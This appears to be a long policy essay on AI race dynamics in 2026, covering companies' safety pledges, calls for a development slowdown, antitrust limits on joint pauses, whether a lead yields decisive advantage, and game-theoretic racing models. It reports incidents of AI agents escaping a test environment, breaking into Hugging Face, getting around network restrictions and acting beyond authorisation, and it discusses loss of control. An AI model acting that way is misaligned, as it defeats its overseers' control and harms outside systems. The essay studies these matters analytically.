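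Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

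Both companies can reasonably argue that if one careless company already endangers the public, another company's restraint protects few people and loses it customers. But suppose three companies protect their models at levels 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, and the first two may each drop to just above the least careful rival. Level 4 then becomes acceptable to all three, although two would have preferred to stay much higher. OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk gives limited protection, because another risky system adds less risk once a worse one is on the market.

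These clauses also permit a company to do less when a rival does less without obliging it to do more when a rival does more. A conditional pledge suited to a trust dilemma would do both. Companies sometimes match a rival's improvements without any clause, and Amodei relies on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

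### Who asked for limits in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in an interview that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

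On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so signing the letter committed no one to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that also referred to "some point in the future".

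On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had held back a model on its own.

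| Company | Position in autumn 2026 | What its leaders wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | At or near the front | A law that lets government block training and releases |
| OpenAI | At or near the front | Mandatory national rules (September); thresholds that companies agree on (November) |
| Google | Close behind | Support for Amodei's direction and for a global pact on human control |
| xAI | Further behind | Support for Amodei |
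| Meta | Further behind | No industry-wide slowdown |

If companies wanted limits in order to preserve a lead, the leaders would favour them and the others would object. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta fit that pattern, but xAI does not. Musk may hope to catch up while the leaders wait. He was in a similar position in March 2023, when he registered xAI and signed a public call for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4. Since companies could seek limits either to keep a lead or to catch up, comparing who supports them does not show whether they are seeking an advantage. The terms that companies propose and what they agree to give up are better evidence.

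The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weak evidence because signing it required little of the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, which is why companies that had disagreed about a slowdown two weeks earlier could all sign. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Amodei gives the Accord more credit because it recommends industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

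### Fixing a lead and raising rivals' costs

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI published rival proposals within hours of each other. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and to let regulators block models. He also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, companies would agree on those limits among themselves, and OpenAI does not name anyone to enforce them. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist has admitted that this score is hard to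 compare between companies.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, because audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 20 per cent for one with sales of $1 billion.

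Amodei answers that the law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Small businesses that adapt models for their customers would be exempt, which addresses much of Sacks's complaint about the "long tail" of small models. The exemption would help a start-up challenger less, because the company would have to start paying to comply just as its models became good enough to compete with Anthropic's.

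Whether the speed limit would protect Anthropic's lead depends on which models it covers. Suppose one company is four months ahead and the law makes it wait three months before using its new model for research. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, the follower does not have to wait, and the leader would keep only about one month of its lead if its research stopped completely without the new model. If every company must wait after each large improvement on its own previous model, the gap stays roughly the same. Anthropic's voluntary version, a 14-day wait, covers new models that advance the frontier, so it restricts Anthropic mainly when Anthropic leads. That counts against the idea that the company designed the rule to preserve its lead, although 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants in law.

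Critics have a better argument about timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". In his second essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that day, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Investors may have expected rules that keep out competitors, or they may have admired the caution, and the price rise alone is not enough to tell which.

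Amodei's earlier statements are mixed evidence on whether his support for limits depends on his company's lead. He asked the Senate for testing, audits and other regulation in July 2023, when Anthropic was small and behind OpenAI, so he supported rules before he had a lead. But he now writes that the 2023 proposals to pause or slow development made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about safety. He came to support a slowdown at about the same time as his company took the lead. His two reasons are the Hugging Face incident, which happened in the same months, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Either could have changed someone's mind whether or not their company was ahead.

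He also opposes some things that a large company seeking protection would want. Such a company would more naturally ask for a single national standard and for immunity in return for compliance. He would let states pass stricter laws than Congress, and he would keep companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they had followed every federal rule. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with him on both points but doubts that the main safety commitment has fully survived. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, thezvi writes, but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a small example of competition limiting a safety measure that the companies probably believe in.

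In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish company and a conscientious one both do best to ask for a binding limit on everyone, since both prefer joint restraint to an open race. Such calls are therefore weak evidence of motive, and a company that asks for limits while it continues to race is not necessarily a hypocrite. Stopping alone is stronger evidence, because a selfish company in that game would never do it.

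### Companies that stopped alone

OpenAI paused training more than once and cancelled a release without a promise from its rivals to do the same. Axios reported that in August 2026 it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that got around its network restrictions during training, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that later in September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

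NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Google's model releases make this claim believable, even though companies like to describe their own sacrifices. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Amodei, counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

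Anthropic's delay is a smaller example. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it. He says that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which recovers part of the lost time. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

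Liability could explain much of this, even if the company cared about neither the public nor its rivals. Suppose an early release would earn a company 20 more than waiting, but carries a 5 per cent chance of an incident that costs 600 in damages and lost customers. The expected loss is 30, so the company waits, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI had already had one serious incident, into which a senator had opened an inquiry by early September, and a second of the same kind would look far worse to a jury. Liability would also explain why OpenAI stopped training and testing as well as releases, since its agents had reached outside systems while still unreleased.

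A reputation for safety can also improve a company's position, as it may attract recruits and cautious customers. But if avoiding any loss counts as protecting a company's position, the relative-advantage claim becomes true of any sensible business decision. If position instead means a company's standing against particular competitors, OpenAI gave some of it up to avoid a loss of its own, which is evidence against the strong version of the claim. It counts less against the weak version, because the pauses were short and followed incidents that had made the danger hard to ignore.

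A company's leaders and staff may also disagree about whether to race. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Staff who are hard to replace can make it harder for their employer to race. Anthropic had already lost the Defense Department's business when it refused to drop two limits on military use, a decision that is hard to explain as an attempt to get ahead of OpenAI.

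### Competition law and joint slowdowns

A company willing to slow down if its rivals do too may be unable to arrange this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without weighing their effects. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits with the harm to competition.

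*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow development could count as an agreement to limit output. A safety motive probably would not save the pact if a court treated it as per se illegal. Companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers similarly defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

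Courts have good reason for this suspicion. Suppose two companies each spend 30 a year trying to overtake the other, and their efforts mostly cancel out. If they agree to spend 10 each, each saves 20, whether or not the slower pace makes anyone safer. Carmakers have done something similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

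Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law already permits it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

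Kanter is probably right about sharing information on attacks or faults in models, which resembles the exchanges of cybersecurity data that the government approved in 2014. He is less convincing about agreements on the pace of development, which competitors are supposed to decide separately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that harder question to a panel of contributors in November, and it remains unresolved.

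The law still allows any company to slow down alone, so pauses like OpenAI's raise no problem. A company may also publish its own policy and change it after watching what others do. The matching clauses are therefore legally safer than a contract, though a public offer to slow down if a named rival does the same could look like an invitation to collude. Embedded evaluators pose little legal risk because they don't require companies to coordinate, which may be one reason Altman could match Amodei's offer within hours.

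Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds all of them. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to efforts to influence legislation, even with that motive. A limit imposed by Congress would not be an agreement between competitors, so it would solve the antitrust problem whether a company's motives were sincere or self-interested.

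Guidance from the Justice Department would be quicker than a statute but would protect companies less. Companies would know when federal officials intend to sue, and judges might find the guidance persuasive. But it would not stop customers or excluded competitors from suing under the Sherman Act and recovering three times their losses.

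## Would being first with advanced AI bring a lasting advantage?

A company that leads its rivals by three months can earn a lot of money before they catch up. The same lead might bring a state some extra exports, or it might bring dominance over every other country. The strongest arguments for racing assume something close to dominance.

### What a decisive advantage requires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of a decisive strategic advantage into the AI debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition: technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". This is a very high standard. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but judges that it failed in all three wars.

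Being first with advanced AI would meet Bostrom's standard only if four things were true:

1. AI improves so fast after some point that a short lead in time becomes a large lead in ability.
2. The leading state can turn that ability into force or wealth while it is still ahead.
3. Rivals can't close the gap by building, copying or stealing, and can't stop the project.
4. The leader can get round other countries' nuclear weapons.

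Katzke and Futerman treat a fast jump in AI capability and a way around nuclear deterrence as the essential conditions for a lasting advantage. They argue that if AI improved gradually, other states would start their own projects and keep up.

### The case for a decisive lead

Bostrom thought the answer depended mostly on how quickly AI improved. He looked at past contests over nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles, in which the runner-up usually followed within a few years and sometimes within months. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project would probably get there alone. If the change took decades, several projects would arrive at about the same time. AI that does AI research could make the change quick, because each improved system would help build a better one.

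Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war as one-sided as the Gulf War of 1991. He thinks the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks in a ground war of 100 hours, while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in under a decade, and he believes a lead of a few months might be enough if progress were very fast. He also expects the leader to find even the quietest submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for each missile a rival could fire.

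Amodei's version, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), relies less on the technology. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead, even a temporary one, by scaling quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until its adversaries were better off joining than competing. He called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In this account the advantage lasts because the coalition grows, so the initial lead, which his own company would presumably supply, only has to last long enough to recruit members.

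The 1991 Gulf War is a discouraging precedent for a lasting advantage. The United States had no military equal for years afterwards, yet North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The coalition's victory may also owe less to technology than Aschenbrenner supposes. Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's better weapons did so much damage because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post sentries. US Marines in much older tanks also suffered few losses.

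### How fast could the leader pull away?

The size of a lead is the time between leader and follower multiplied by the pace of progress. Aschenbrenner's century in a decade is ten times the ordinary pace. Amodei hopes for about the same in biology. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress would separate the two sides:

| Lead in calendar time | Ordinary pace | 10 times faster | 40 times faster |
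| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.25 years | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 7 months | 0.6 years | 6 years | 23 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 80 years |

If progress ran at ten times its usual pace, building a lead as large as the one in the Gulf War would take at least two years. For seven months to be enough, progress would have to run about 40 times faster than usual. The follower would also speed up once it reached the same level, so it need not fall further behind in calendar time. The gap in ability would shrink once progress slowed again.

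Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that more efficient software means proportionally more research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer and progress keeps slowing. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their estimate for a chess program was below 1 and some others were above 1, so the evidence is inconclusive.

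Any part of research that AI does not speed up also limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and the remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before, research as a whole is only about 3.6 times faster. Large experiments could easily be such a bottleneck, since they use scarce chips however clever their designer is.

People inside the companies may misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, and METR's 2026 follow-up suggested a real speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many programmers by then refused to do some tasks without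 AI. Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development is plausible, but no controlled test has shown anything close to a fortyfold pace.

### Turning ability into force and wealth

An AI's designs still have to be turned into equipment. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant plan for drone swarms. People must still build the factories and an army must work out how to use the drones, which takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree and hold back information. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would build the factories too. That might work eventually, but people would still have to build the first robots.

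Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are the most likely way to use a lead quickly. Fearon accepts that a state would gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least in the short run, if it could disable a rival's military networks while clearing intruders out of its own. Mateusz is more doubtful. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare. Much of that time went into gathering intelligence about the target, which he thinks is harder to automate than writing code. China would also guard its systems better than Iran did.

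Wealth is slower still, if Jeffrey Ding is right. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that national power depends less on inventing a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy, than on spreading it. What matters most for that is a large supply of ordinary engineers. He draws on three industrial revolutions:

- Britain pulled ahead from the late eighteenth century although France had many of Europe's best scientists. Britain had more mechanics who could build iron machinery and adapt it from one trade to another.
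- In the decades before 1914 Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Its firms carried machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another, and its colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.
- Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Computers spread further through American business, partly because American universities trained more software engineers.

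Ding's three cases have other possible explanations. The United States had an enormous home market before 1914, and the crash in share and land prices around 1990 would have hurt Japan however many programmers it had. A more serious objection is that machine tools and computers needed skilled people, whereas advanced AI might supply the skill itself. That would remove the shortage of skilled people that Ding's theory depends on, and a head start would matter more. Firms would still have to reorganise, however. Factories began fitting electric motors in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants to suit the motors.

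### Can rivals keep up?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That figure is smaller partly because it includes American open models such as Meta's. Neither estimate covers the models of late 2026. The real gaps may have been somewhat larger, because both estimates leave out models that companies use internally before release, and developers who are behind can train their models for well-known tests.

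A lead of that size is decisive only if progress becomes extremely fast or the leader finds a way to lengthen it. Export controls on chips are meant to lengthen it, but Aschenbrenner himself doubts that they will be enough. He thinks China can make adequate chips, since Huawei's is only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's equivalent, and he points out that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also considers American laboratories so insecure that China could steal the algorithms, or even a finished model. He offers this as a reason to hurry and to secure the laboratories, but it is equally a reason to think that the lead would be short.

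In another chapter of the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. They argue that even a state that did get ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, which would discourage it from gambling on that lead.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a state that wanted to dominate them would have to destroy those weapons first or block every one they launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

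In a disarming strike, the attacker must find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. If there are 200 targets and each attack independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it is 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly a one in five chance of losing cities. No attacker could know which figure was right, because nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real targets. Failures would not be independent either, as one wrong assumption about submarines could make every attack on them fail.

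Defenders can also make the problem harder, for example by using decoys or disconnecting command systems from outside networks. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon follows, argues that combining the data from all the attacker's sensors would then take more computation than any machine could do. Problems that are intractable in general can have good approximate solutions, but an approximation that missed two submarines would not be good enough for the attacker.

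A perfect defence against nuclear attack would also be hard to build. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that expected its missiles to fail could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Fearon suggests that Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, was partly a response to American missile defence.

Fearon's argument depends on defenders having time to respond. Russia unveiled Poseidon in 2018, 16 years after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, and a very fast jump in AI would not give defenders that long. But some of the measures he lists take only days, such as sending more submarines to sea and keeping bombers in the air. The attacker would also be short of time, because it would have to build and deploy the new weapons before anyone noticed. The one exception Fearon admits is an AI that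 could reliably control the minds of a country's leaders, which would defeat deterrence. He regards this as fanciful and thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries.

If Fearon is right, a rich state with advanced AI still could not conquer even North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. It could do more against countries without nuclear weapons, or in disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Fearon worries most about Taiwan, where better targeting might let China disable American forces in the region early in a war. He guesses that AI will on balance favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

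### Leaders act on what they believe

Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, argues that the true size of the advantage matters less for peace than what leaders believe about it. The United States overestimated Soviet missile strength after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and John Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The actual number was probably four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

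Mueller's main concern about AI is preventive attack. Suppose a government values domination by its rival at −100 and puts the chance of it at *p*. Sabotage would stop the rival's project three times out of four, but would bring retaliation, which the government values at −20. The government gains from attacking if 75*p* is more than 20, that is, if *p* is above about 27 per cent. A government that believes the chance is 40 per cent would attack even if the true chance is 2 per cent.

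Anyone who races openly for a decisive lead risks interference from rivals. Katzke and Futerman observe that a rival will have reason to interfere unless it does not understand what is at stake, does not know about the project or thinks it can win. A project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide, and if the rival thinks it can win, the race is close and victory is uncertain.

Mueller does not think an attack is inevitable. Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Still, he advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI can do, though he admits that governments have little influence over this, since companies attract investment by overselling it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), he and David Frelinger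 propose making the belief less dangerous by making the American AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting the industry's progress.

Sarah Kreps, in the same RAND collection, argues that the danger comes from the long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to advanced AI, and concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer. Openness would probably help, as the satellite photographs eventually did. It is less clear that speed would help, because it leaves less time to discover that a belief was wrong.

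### If the lead is decisive, moderate or brief

The relative-advantage claim would be strongest if the lead were decisive. Unless they feared the AI system itself, states could then be expected to spend almost without limit, deny chips to their rivals and reject any agreement that might let another state develop advanced AI first. Compensation would be worthless, since the losing state could not make the winner keep paying. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks treaties would fail because each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other would.

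A power with a moderate lead might sell more, spy better and win wars against non-nuclear opponents, but it could not overrun another nuclear state. It would still want to be ahead, though other interests could outweigh that desire. Fearon expects the United States and China to share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow both came to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. In the RAND model of two racing countries, where the winner's prize is 10 and the shared cost is 1, raising the loser's prize from 2 to 7 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

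If a lead of a few months brought no lasting gain, then, contrary to the usual advice, a state that cared about its position should spend less on being first and more on training engineers and getting AI into its factories, hospitals and army. If it kept spending heavily to be first, it would be pursuing status, as the United States did with Apollo, or would be mistaken about the value of the lead. Companies could still have good reason to race for sales, even if their governments had little reason to race.

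The evidence on gaps and on nuclear weapons makes a moderate or brief lead more likely than a decisive one, at least against nuclear powers. The greatest uncertainty is how fast AI-driven research would move, because a very fast jump would weaken both the arguments that rivals could catch up and those that they could adapt. Governments can differ widely in what they expect from a lead, so anyone testing the relative-advantage claim has to find out what officials thought the lead was worth before judging whether their spending fits the claim.

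## Racing when the technology may also harm the winner

A state gains nothing from a lead in advanced AI if it loses control of its own system. Racing makes that more likely, because skipping tests and precautions saves time. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to study whether rivals who know this would race anyway, and have reached different conclusions.

### Trading safety for speed

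*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much later work starts from, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

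A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing a level just below 0.5, which gives it almost a 0.5 chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the follower, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, so the follower has no reason to overtake.

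A leader with a lead of *d* can maintain a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent if enmity is 1 and 40 per cent if it is 0.5. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects this calculation. A leader with no ill will towards the follower must still cut corners to stay ahead if the follower fears it. Even a selfish leader should therefore give up a lot to make its victory less frightening, because lowering the follower's enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's chance of success, from 30 to 60 per cent. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies lowers enmity by promising to share the benefits of AI, but raises it by promising military superiority.

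Enmity in this model depends on what the winner could do to the loser as well as on dislike, and it is measured relative to disaster. If a government comes to think that disaster is twice as far below victory as it had believed, its enmity halves, even if it trusts its rival no more than before. With a lead of 0.3, halving the follower's enmity in this way would cut the risk of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent.

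### More teams and more information

Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's ability at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill counts compared with recklessness. The table applies their formulas to a maximum of 2, which means that the widest possible gap in ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. It shows the chance of disaster:

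| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. But it can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If the maximum skill is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

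Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also adds danger. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to cut corners that it would lack without that knowledge. This counts against Sarah Kreps's proposal, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, for a more open race. But the model covers only information about the teams' ability. Governments that want to hold back together need to know what the other side is doing, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

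The paper notes that its model also leaves out enmity that differs between teams, uncertainty about abilities and a race that unfolds step by step. The teams can't attack one another, negotiate or decline to build AI. Abraham and colleagues add that the model doesn't explain why the teams invest in AI.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state can pause. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races. The leader fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, but the laggard's only chance is to take that risk while the leader is being careful. It may therefore be harder to persuade the weaker state to accept a moratorium. Uncertainty helps here too. If neither state is sure what it takes to build superintelligence, neither can be confident that a sprint would win, so pausing makes sense in more cases.

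### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is a mistake even if the premises of those who favor it are true. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The case for racing needs both premises, because there would be little to race for without a decisive advantage and no reason to expect rivals to race if states were not like this. They argue that the same premises also imply three dangers.

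The first danger is war. If a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would see a project to build one as a threat to its existence. Attacking data centres or chip factories would be dangerous, but the rival might do it anyway, hoping to keep the war limited and avoid permanent inferiority. Better security doesn't solve this problem. Stealing the research would let the rival keep pace and deny the project a lead, but if security prevents theft, force is the rival's main remaining option. Very tight security also tends to concentrate the project in one place, which makes it easier to attack.

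Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to radically transformative AI in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Games are weak evidence about war because the players don't suffer its losses, but this one at least shows that people in that position can find an attack reasonable.

The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave researchers little time to find out whether their methods of control still work on the new system. A machine able to defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it. If the premise is true, both the probability of losing control and the resulting harm are therefore greater, although Katzke and Futerman take no position on how high that probability is.

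The third danger is that whoever runs the project could take over the country, as in the coup discussed earlier, so a government that raced to save democracy could lose it at home. A superintelligence that protected a constitution would have to refuse some of its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Deciding which orders it should refuse takes public debate, and a fast, secret project would prevent that debate.

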